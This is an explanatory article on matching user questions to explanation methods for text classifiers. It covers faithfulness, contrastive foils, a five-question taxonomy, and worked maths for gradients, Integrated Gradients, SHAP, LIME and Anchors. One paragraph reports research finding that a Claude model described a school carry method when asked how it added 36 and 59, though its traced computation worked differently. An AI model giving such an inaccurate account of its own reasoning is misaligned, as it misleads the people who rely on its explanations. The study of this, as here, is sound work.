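# Matching user questions to explanation methods for text models

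## Text classifiers and the terms used to explain them

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Explanation methods are techniques for showing a person why such a model gave the output it did. Some score the words of the input, some retrieve examples from the data the model learned from, and some write a sentence in plain English. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, surveyed these methods and paired each family of methods with a question, such as which words mattered most for a prediction. Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022), in *Mediators*, applied five of those questions to dialogue, where a user asks in ordinary words and a program has to pick the explanation that fits. How well questions and methods match depends on what a classifier computes and on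 what people mean when they ask why.

### From a sentence to a probability

A classifier works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. *Behind the pipeline*, part of a course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, shows how a small sentiment classifier processes two sentences. One of them, "I hate this so much!", becomes eight integers, one for each of the five words, one for the exclamation mark, and two for the markers at the start and end.

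The model swaps each integer for a vector, a long list of numbers (768 is a common length in smaller models), and passes the vectors through layers that mix information between tokens. A last component, the head, reduces the result to one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. They can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them to probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, the probability of "positive" is

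$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{pos}}} + e^{z_{\text{neg}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}})}}$$

where $z_{\text{pos}}$ and $z_{\text{neg}}$ are the two logits. For "I hate this so much!" the logits came out at 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive, which gives probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005. Only the gap between the logits matters. Adding ten to both would leave the probabilities where they were.

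The running example is a line from a film review: "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy". The stray space before the 's comes from the dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In the survey by Madsen and colleagues, a classifier predicts that the line is positive with probability 0.91, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 between the logits. The true label, the answer people judge correct, is also positive. The 0.91 is invented for illustration, as are the explanations given for the line in the survey and by Feldhus and colleagues. They show what a method's output looks like but are not evidence that the method works.

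A classifier's prediction can differ from the true label. Another invented example in the survey is "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", whose true label is negative. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18, so it wrongly predicts positive.

Many explanation methods start from a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each of the model's input numbers. Each slope is the ratio of the change in the output to a tiny change in that input number. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the method computes slopes for the numbers in the vector that represents the word, then combines these hundreds of slopes into one score per word. If the slopes for "best" are steep, a small change to its vector would shift the probability of "positive" considerably; if they are near zero, the probability would hardly move. The slopes describe only the effect of small changes,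 so they don't show for certain what would happen if a reviewer deleted "best" altogether.

### What an explanation covers and whether it is true

Gradient scores are a post-hoc explanation, meaning that someone computes them after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model whose structure serves as the explanation, such as a small decision tree whose branches a person can follow. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe the two approaches as rival schools. Supporters of built-in interpretability hold that people can explain only models designed to be explained. Supporters of post-hoc methods think that explaining a black-box model is hard but possible. In practice, companies tend to take an off-the-shelf model and think about explanation afterwards, which favours post-hoc methods.

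A built-in explanation can still be wrong. Attention, for example, is a mechanism that weighs the internal vectors at each position in a sentence. Its weights once seemed to show which words mattered, but they may not, because earlier layers may already have blended the vectors across positions. A large weight at the position of "comedy" therefore need not mean that the word "comedy" strongly affected the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified".

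Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the 0.91 for the comedy line. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example how it relates the words in its vocabulary to each other. All five questions that Feldhus and colleagues used in dialogue are local, so a user cannot assume that the answers apply to other predictions. Even if "unpredictable" pushed the comedy line towards positive, it might push a complaint about a film's sound towards negative.

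Two further terms describe the quality of an explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping them separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite earlier findings that sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a widely used text model, learn to largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contains a rating like "7 / 10". For such a classifier, an explanation that highlighted the reviewer's praise for the acting would be plausible but not faithful. A faithful explanation would highlight "7 / 10", even though that might look crude to a reader.

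An explanation can describe a method that works but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the computation inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method children learn at school, with a carried 1. That method does give 95, which makes the account convincing, but the account leaves out both paths the researchers found. Their tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it cannot rule out that some carrying also happened elsewhere.

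Faithfulness matters more when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. For the same reason, tests of faithfulness should not use true labels. A faithful explanation of the mistake on "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" should show whatever pushed the model towards positive, perhaps "handsome", even though most readers would underline "unfulfilling".

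An explanation can help users make better decisions even when it misrepresents how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although every highlight misreported what the model had used. Similarly, simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output, measures a useful property of explanations that is not the same as their truth.

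Researchers can test whether an explanation method is faithful by building a model for which they already know the right answer. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial tokens into a portion of real texts and let those tokens determine the label. They then tested classifiers on texts where only the planted tokens revealed the label. A classifier trained on the mix of altered and original texts scored close to 100 percent, while one trained only on the original data scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. The first classifier must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

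The results depended on details that a user would never notice. For BERT classifiers with a single planted token, scoring each word by the length of its gradient vector ranked the planted token first about 99 percent of the time. Averaging the values in that vector instead ranked it first about 40 percent of the time. Scoring by length was also much less reliable on LSTMs, an older type of network. These figures come from one training run per model and a simple kind of shortcut, so they are not a final ranking of the methods. Still, they make it hard to call a method faithful without naming the model and the task, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

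### Why the question comes before the method

A person who reads the comedy line and sees the prediction may ask, "Why positive?" They may want a cause, meaning whatever in the text or the training data produced this output. Answering that requires information from the model. Or they may want a justification, meaning a reason to think that "positive" is a good verdict. "Calling a film the best comedy of the year is praise" is a justification, and a person who had never run the classifier could write it. Miller (2017) makes this distinction explicitly in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made.

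The person may instead have expected something else and want to know why it did not happen. Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, considers this the normal case. People usually ask why an event happened rather than some alternative, which is called the foil. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil might be leaving the door closed, opening the window, or Michael opening the door instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner wondered why she did not leave the door closed. It does not help if the questioner wondered why she did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

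Knowing the foil also makes the explainer's job easier. Miller describes an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the explainer only has to point to eight legs instead of six. Without a foil, a full explanation of "spider" would also have to cover every other feature, such as eyes, wings and stingers.

Miller also found that people explain selectively. They pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number and do not expect the complete set. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that an explanation short enough for a person to use cannot reflect the model perfectly. The foil at least gives a principled reason for leaving some causes out.

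People usually leave the foil unsaid. Other people can often guess it from tone and context, but a program has to infer it or ask. Defaulting to "rather than not positive" generally doesn't help much, because that amounts to asking for all the causes again. Not everyone agrees that a foil always exists. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions have no foil, and that people ask these out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. A program that always demanded a foil would serve those people badly.

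With only two classes, part of the problem disappears. The probability of "positive" depends solely on the gap between the logits, so its gradient is

$$\nabla p_{\text{pos}} = p_{\text{pos}}(1 - p_{\text{pos}})\,\nabla(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}})$$

The factor in front is the same for every word (about 0.08 for the comedy line), so gradient scores for "positive" rank the words exactly as scores for "positive rather than negative" would. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) separates explaining why one outcome occurred rather than another from finding a minimal change to the input that would lead to another outcome. The two are distinct when there are many classes, but this distinction is also less clear when there are only two.

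Even with a text classifier, the foil in a person's question may not be a class. Someone might ask why a review was classified as positive when a similar one was classified as negative, or why the same review was classified as negative last month. Word scores for that review alone can't answer either question, because the first requires a comparison with the other review and the second requires a comparison with an earlier state of the system.

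### From classifiers to generated text

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, but most text models people now use directly, especially chatbots, generate open-ended text one token at a time. The model selects each token from tens of thousands, so the foil matters far more than it does for a classifier. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary word scores tend to be highest for the last word, "from", which explains the "-ing" but little else. Scores for "barking" rather than "crying" highlight "dog", but when the foil is "walking", they highlight "stop".

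Generated tokens also become inputs for the next step, which changes what a word score means. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied a gradient-based method to a model's answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the total score, and the question received 25 percent. Those scores describe how the model arrived at its next token. To find out which part of the prompt led to the answer, a user needs a different calculation that holds the generated tokens fixed and scores only the prompt.

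## The taxonomy: five questions and five kinds of explanation

Even people who work on explanation methods can have trouble choosing one. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of 43 people, most of them in explainable AI. Nine had not known which method to choose, and 20 gave a method's popularity as a reason for using it. A list that matches questions to methods could help them, and a program that explains models in conversation would need one too. Madsen and colleagues provide such a list, though they made it mainly to organise research.

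### Ten questions about a classifier

Madsen and colleagues arrange post-hoc methods in a grid. Each row is a way of communicating an explanation, such as highlighting words or showing a training example. They chose this arrangement because every explanation has to leave something out, so a reader needs to know what each kind includes.

The rows run from concrete to abstract. Highlighting can only mark words in the text, whereas an explanatory sentence can mention ideas that appear nowhere in the text, such as what makes a comedy funny. Madsen and colleagues expect that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less accurately.

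The columns show what information each method needs. Black-box methods only run the model and read its output. Other methods also use the training and validation data, the gradients, or the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the vocabulary. White-box methods can use every weight and operation in the model. For comparison, another column lists a few models designed to explain themselves.

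A row can have methods in several columns. Among the methods that score words, SHAP only requires running the model, LIME also requires the dataset, and integrated gradients requires gradients. Someone who can only send texts to a model and read the probabilities can therefore still get word scores. The row for training examples has no black-box entry, so the same person could not use any of the listed methods to find out which examples mattered.

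Five of the ten rows concern a single prediction. The other five cover more of the model, and each has its own question:

- **Concepts:** Which concepts explain a class? For film reviews, a concept could be a genre, and the answer might be that the classifier leans towards "positive" for comedies.
- **Vocabulary:** How does the model relate words to each other? A plot of the embeddings might show words of praise close together.
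- **Ensemble:** Which examples represent the model's behaviour as a whole?
- **Linguistic information:** What does the model use of grammar and sentence structure?
- **Rules:** Which general rules summarise some aspect of the model, such as a rewording that often changes its predictions?

The first of these is a class explanation and the other four are global.

### Five answers about one review

Feldhus and colleagues kept only the five local questions. Their position paper proposes a "Mediator", a program that would explain a model's predictions in conversation, and gives a sample reply to each question about the comedy line. In plain words, they pair the questions with kinds of explanation as follows.

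| What the user asks | Kind of explanation | Reply for "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy" |
|---|---|---|
| Which words mattered most? | Feature attribution | "Best" and "unpredictable". |
| What would break the prediction? | Adversarial example | Put "finest" in place of "best", and the model predicts negative. |
| Which training examples shaped it? | Influential examples | "A delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy", also classified as positive. |
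| What would an opposite case look like? | Counterfactual | Change "best" to "worst" and "unpredictable" to "predictable". |
| What would an explanation in words be? | Rationale | Unpredictable comedies are funny. |

A feature attribution gives each word a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. An influential example is a training example whose removal would noticeably change the model's output or its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A rationale is a justification written as free text.

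The two remaining kinds are both edited texts that change the model's prediction, but they differ in whether the true label also changes. The review with "finest" is an adversarial example because it is still praise, so its true label is still positive and the model's new prediction is wrong. The review with "worst" and "predictable" is a counterfactual, provided the edit is minimal, because it is now a complaint and its true label changes along with the prediction. Madsen and colleagues stress this difference because other researchers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

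A method supplies only part of each reply. An attribution method can pick out the words "best" and "unpredictable", for example, but the program still has to build a sentence around them. Feldhus and colleagues call this step verbalisation and identify it as a missing component.

### Forming a hypothesis and checking it

Feldhus and colleagues argue that a Mediator should draw on all five kinds of explanation. Rationales are the most convincing to people, but the models that write them usually learn from a small set of explanations that people found acceptable. Rationales may therefore lead people to trust the classifier more than they should. Other methods can be more faithful, but a single set of word scores conveys little and does not show cause and effect. The researchers therefore propose giving one short explanation at a time and letting the user ask for more.

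They also suggest an order for using these methods, which they credit to a 2019 study by Hohman and colleagues on how data scientists understand models. The user first forms a hypothesis about the model with the help of attributions and rationales, then checks it with counterfactuals and adversarial examples.

A user who learns that "best" and "unpredictable" mattered most might guess that the classifier responds to praise. The adversarial example counts against this guess because "finest" is also praise but turns the prediction negative, so the classifier must be responding to something narrower. The counterfactual supports the more modest guess that the two words matter together, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. In Madsen and colleagues' example, which uses invented probabilities, changing "best" to "worst" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.59, and the second change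 lowers it to 0.04. The finished counterfactual doesn't show that the prediction was still positive after the first change.

These checks have an advantage over the explanations that prompt them because anyone with access to the model can run the edited text and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, that is a fact about the model, regardless of what suggested the edit. The claim that "unpredictable comedies are funny" has no comparably simple test.

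These checks are not fully independent, though, because they often rely on gradients. HotFlip, a method for finding adversarial examples, and MiCE, a method for finding counterfactuals, both use gradients to decide which words to change, and many attribution methods use gradients too. Madsen and colleagues welcome this reuse of components but point out that doubts about the faithfulness of the word scores may carry over to the methods that rely on them. If the gradient gives an important word a low score, the user's hypothesis will leave that word out and MiCE may never try changing it. A successful edit shows that the changed words matter in that combination, but other words may matter too.

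Influential examples have no role in this procedure, although they could suggest hypotheses. Madsen and colleagues note that such examples are useful for finding accidental patterns in a dataset, since an influential example may share nothing with the user's text except such a pattern. The procedure is still a proposal, and Feldhus and colleagues did not test whether users who follow it understand a model better.

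### Where the questions do not fit

The last of the five pairings is the weakest. Its question, originally worded "What would a generated natural language explanation be?", names a format without specifying what the user wants to know about the prediction. In a spoken or written dialogue, the format doesn't distinguish this answer from the other four, because all five are sentences.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by separating what someone needs explained from how to deliver the explanation. It lists text as one form of delivery, alongside numbers, visuals and interactive tools, and its examples of text include both rationales and counterfactuals. Natural language is a reasonable row for Madsen and colleagues, because their rows are ways of communicating, but turning that row into a question for users causes difficulty. Rewording the question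 as "What was the reason?" would sound more natural, but a list of important words answers that question too.

The questions also don't distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. "What would change the prediction?" could be a request for either. Feldhus and colleagues match a follow-up question about what would "flip the prediction" to adversarial examples, though a counterfactual also flips it. To tell them apart, a person has to decide whether the edited review still counts as praise, because the classifier's prediction may be wrong. The original question about counterfactuals, "What does the model consider a valid opposite example?", is therefore a little misleading, since the model's output shows only whether the prediction changed and people have to judge whether the example is a valid opposite.

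These problems probably come from how the list was made. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) distinguishes between taxonomies of explanation methods, of the explanations that systems provide, and of what users need explained. Each of the ten questions introduces a section of a survey of methods, although together they read like a list of needs. The list therefore could not include a question that no method in the survey addresses.

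The taxonomy therefore leaves out several obvious questions, such as how often the classifier is right about comedies, where its training reviews came from, and how far to trust a probability of 0.91. Influential examples come closest to answering the question about data, but they identify the texts behind one prediction, not who collected the dataset or how. For some people, the missing questions are the main ones. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, give the example of a regulator who may only need to know that a model performs about equally well on two groups of people. They therefore count diagnostic sets, collections of test cases for one aspect of a model's behaviour, as a form of interpretability.

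Cutting the list from ten questions to five loses more. A conversation about one review can sensibly start with local explanations, but Madsen and colleagues warn that these provide only anecdotal evidence about a model. They describe a test by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", even though it contains every word of the second sentence. BERT was right on 17 percent of pairs with this kind of overlap, compared with 83 percent on the standard dataset for the task. Explaining one of these errors might have hinted at the cause, but showing how general the problem was took a whole set of such pairs.

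Global explanations can also help people choose between models. In an experiment described in the same survey, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two classifiers, one of which had been trained on biased data. When a method called SP-LIME chose a representative set of explained examples, 89 percent picked correctly, compared with 75 percent when the examples were chosen at random. Both conditions used local explanations, so the gain came from selecting them to represent the whole model. None of the five questions in the dialogue version is a request for such a selection.

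Madsen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Both orderings are approximate. For example, printing every weight would be a global explanation but about as far from abstract as possible. They selected methods for variety, so large fields such as word scoring get only a few entries, and they left out some kinds of explanation that depend on specially designed models. Their illustrations often show the best case, whereas real methods give accurate and useful local explanations for only some inputs. They do not claim that one kind of explanation is superior, and they offer no numerical comparison because no unified benchmark existed. Feldhus and colleagues call the taxonomy "a starting point" for matching questions to explanations.

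### Other ways to sort the methods

Most taxonomies start from technical properties. According to *GFGE* (2026), it is still common to divide methods by whether they are built in or post-hoc, local or global, and tied to one type of model or applicable to any. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) instead sorts methods for language models by the architecture of the model they explain. A developer can use these divisions to see which methods will run on a given model, but they don't show a user what the answer will be about.

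Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers and found four approaches to classifying explanation methods. Some authors sort by how a method works, some by the result it produces, some by several independent properties, and some mix all of these. Taxonomies often classify the same method differently. LIME appears as a surrogate model (a simple model that imitates a complex one), as an explanation by simplification, and as a measure of feature importance. One taxonomy groups integrated gradients with methods that use gradients, while another groups it with methods that make small changes to the input.

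Counterfactuals are classified even less consistently. One paper in the review treats them as local explanations and another as examples. Speith places them under feature relevance, because they show which changes to the input would produce a different output. All three descriptions are reasonable, which suggests that the mistake is treating the categories as mutually exclusive. Speith's proposal combines several dimensions and lets a method have more than one result.

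The families in the five-question scheme are not stable either. Calderon and Reichart define a counterfactual as the result of a targeted change to a text with everything else held equal. They do not require the true label to change, so they can treat adversarial attacks as counterfactuals, and the "finest" and "worst" edits would belong together. They have no separate category for influential training examples. They also class natural language explanations as built in rather than post-hoc. One of their examples is the paper that introduced CAGE, a method for writing rationales, whereas Madsen and colleagues list CAGE as post-hoc.

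Taxonomies that sort methods by question can still differ in which questions they list. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) lists only two about individual decisions: why the model made this decision, and why the decision would differ if the input had been different. This avoids the question about format and the need to know a true label, but a user who wants to find errors in the model and a user who wants to see an opposite case would get the same treatment. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) adds that one method can sometimes answer several questions, even though different questions call for different approaches.

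A taxonomy can also keep many dimensions at once. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, merged the categories from more than 50 surveys into one detailed scheme for comparing methods, but left out the analysis of who needs an explanation and why. Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, adapted a later version of that scheme to explanations that users get by prompting a language model, and added the audience and the goal.

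Their taxonomy subdivides what Madsen and colleagues treat as a single row. Its three parts are the context, how a system generates and presents the explanation, and the evaluation. The possible goals are to help people understand the model, to inform them about the task, and to help them spot the model's errors. "Unpredictable comedies are funny" might inform people about the task but do little to help them understand the model. The taxonomy also lists 15 properties that an explanation might need, including stating how certain the model is and acknowledging the explanation's own limits. It lists counterfactuals as one type of output, so asking for an explanation in words does not determine what the explanation should contain.

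The question can depend on who is asking. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe a system that looks for unusual events in drone images, such as a bus on a bike path. The operator asks why the event is abnormal, a developer asks how the model detected it, a field agent asks what is happening and how to respond, and an auditor asks whether the decision followed policy. Only the developer's question clearly matches one that Madsen and colleagues list.

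The audience does not determine the method either. Dhar and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for people affected by a decision and for professionals who use a model's output, such as doctors, and the family of methods that includes SHAP for developers and auditors. But in their worked example, they choose SHAP for a doctor and recommend showing the scores as a ranked bar chart. They describe their matches as starting points, and, as the example shows, the way a system presents a result can make a technical method suitable for people other than developers and auditors.

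Sorting by question lets users start from what they want to know, without having to decide whether they need a gradient or a surrogate model. Speith similarly thinks that taxonomies based on results suit people choosing a method for an application, since they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. Speith also proposes a decision tree in which similar questions can come up at several points, so that one method can serve different purposes.

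The five-question version leaves out the columns of the original grid. Two methods in the same row can differ in the access they need, how faithful they are and how long they take. LIME often has to run a model hundreds of times for one explanation, according to Dhar and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues consider influence functions, a standard way to find influential examples, too slow for inspecting a model in real time. A Mediator could therefore correctly recognise a question about training examples and still be unable to answer it during the conversation.

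## Formal analysis: which words and which training examples mattered

The question "Which words mattered most?" has several versions, and attribution methods differ in which one they address. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) describe an assumption behind all of these methods, that the more important a word is for a prediction, the more the output should change when someone removes or changes that word. The assumption doesn't specify which other words are present when the word is removed or changed, and its measured importance can depend entirely on them.

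Suppose a sentiment classifier scores the text "not bad" and its parts as follows, with scores above zero counting as positive.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| no words | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the score by 2, but adding it to "not" raises the score by 2. Both figures correctly describe the effect of "bad", but an attribution method has to use one of them or combine them into a single number.

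### Slopes and Integrated Gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient at the text itself. Its score for word $i$ is

$$E_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, p_c(x) \right\rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for the word, $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$, and the double bars stand for the length of the gradient. A length is never negative, so this score can't show whether a word pushed the probability up or down.

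To apply slopes to the example, let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts of "not" and "bad" in the text, each between 0 and 1. The function $F(u,v) = -u - 2v + 4uv$ matches all four scores. With both words fully present, its slope is 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad". These slopes equal the drops in score from deleting each word because $F$ is linear in each variable separately.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case in which the slope and the effect of removing an input differ completely. An output climbs from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the slope is zero and the gradient method gives the input no credit, although setting it to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, collects slopes over a whole route:

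1. Choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. For text, they use vectors filled with zeros.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and compute the gradient at many points on the way.
3. Average these gradients and multiply each by the distance that its input number has moved.

As a formula, the score for input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

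and a word's score is the sum over the numbers in its vector. For "not bad", the slope for "not" rises from −1 to 3 along the line, which averages 1. The slope for "bad" rises from −2 to 2, which averages 0.

The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the score of "not bad" and the score of no words. This property, called completeness, always holds for Integrated Gradients, so developers can use it to check their calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5 percent of that difference, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

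Completeness doesn't show that the baseline was a good choice. Vectors of zeros don't correspond to any text, and neither do the points between them and the real input. Sundararajan and colleagues defend using zeros because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words. The method adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes that each word makes:

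$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $N$ is the set of all $M$ words, $S$ is a set of words already present, and $v(S)$ is the model's score for those words alone. "Not" changes the score by −1 when it comes first and by +3 when it follows "bad", so its Shapley value is 1. "Bad" changes the score by −2 when it comes first and by +2 when it follows "not", so its Shapley value is 0.

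Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason to prefer these values. Among methods whose scores add up to an approximation of the output, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The scores account exactly for the output.
- Missing features score zero.
- If a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score doesn't fall.

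Other reasonable requirements lead to different methods. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

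Exact Shapley values require $2^M$ versions of a text. That is 256 for the eight tokens of the comedy line and over a billion for 30 tokens. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of versions and fits a linear formula to the results, giving a version with $|z|$ words the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the formula must match both exactly. For "not bad", the best fit under this constraint is again 1 and 0.

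LIME also fits a linear formula, but it chooses the weights differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random words from the text, run the model on each result, and look for the word weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g_w(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the model, $g_w$ is the linear formula, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original text. They also cap the number of words in the explanation.

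If all four versions of "not bad" count equally, and the cap allows both words, LIME gives "not" a score of 1 and "bad" a score of 0. As the weight on the empty text shrinks towards zero, these scores approach 3 and 2. So whether "bad" matters depends on how LIME defines a nearby text. The equal-weight formula also scores the whole phrase "not bad" at 0, while the model scores it at +1, because no linear formula can represent two words that reverse each other. Ribeiro and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user.

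LIME can still reveal a serious fault when words act more independently. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism for 94 percent of unseen posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Even rough scores would be enough to show that the classifier was relying on email headers.

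### Anchors: words that are enough

Anchors returns a short list of words instead of scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of words that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the rest of the text. Its precision is the share of altered texts containing the anchor for which the model's prediction stays the same:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\bigr] \geq \tau$$

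The paper sets the precision threshold $\tau$ to 0.95. Among anchors that are precise enough, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage, which is the probability that an altered text contains all the anchor's words. The search starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the word that seems to raise precision most. The full version keeps several candidate lists at once.

Suppose the method alters "not bad" by deleting each word outside the anchor half of the time. Anchoring "not" alone keeps the prediction positive in half of the altered texts, and so does anchoring "bad" alone. Only the two together pass the threshold, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of one quarter. The anchor must therefore include "bad", even though that word has a Shapley value of 0.

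| Method | "not" | "bad" | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 2 | Slope at the full text |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | Average slope between no words and the full text |
| Shapley values, Kernel SHAP | 1 | 0 | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
| LIME | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | Weight in a linear imitation of the model |
| Anchors | included | included | Part of a set that secures the prediction |

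Anchors can leave out words that matter. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) used a classifier that predicts positive if a review contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the highest score and gave "not" and "bad" equal, smaller scores. Anchors returned only "good", which is correct as a list of words sufficient for the prediction. But a user who took it for a list of all the important words would not learn that "not" and "bad" together also make the prediction positive.

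Another of their results is harder to defend. For a classifier that requires both "very" and "good", the anchor included "very" when a review contained the word four times, but not when it contained it five times. With more copies, at least one "very" usually survives the random deletions, so the anchor no longer needs to include it. LIME avoids this problem by deleting all copies of a word together. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also proves that, for a model that only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of one and every other word zero.

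### Why a score does not show what would flip the prediction

Deleting "bad" takes the model's score from +1 to −1 and turns the prediction negative. The word itself gets a score of 0 because that score averages two large effects in opposite directions. A user who saw the 0 might wrongly conclude that deleting the word would make no difference.

Reading the scores more carefully would not help, because two classifiers can have the same Shapley values and respond differently to the same edit. A second classifier might give "not" +1, "bad" 0 and "not bad" +1. Its Shapley values are also 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", but deleting "bad" does not change its output as it does the first classifier's.

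Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove more generally that complete and linear attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This holds for any moderately flexible class of models, and neural networks easily qualify. Such failures are possible but don't necessarily happen for every text. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that once a concrete task is defined, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. For "not bad", one run without "bad" is enough to show how removing the word changes the prediction. Longer texts have far more possible edits, so other methods search for edits that flip a prediction.

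### Scores against a foil

Attribution adapts well to questions of the form "Why A rather than B?". The method explains the difference between the two logits, $z_A - z_B$, instead of the score for class A.

For example, a news classifier might have the classes football, rugby and politics. Suppose the word "match" adds 2 to the logits for football and rugby and nothing to the logit for politics. If all three logits are otherwise 0, "match" raises the probability of football from 0.33 to 0.47. The word therefore matters for "football" but not for "football rather than rugby", because the two additions cancel out in that comparison.

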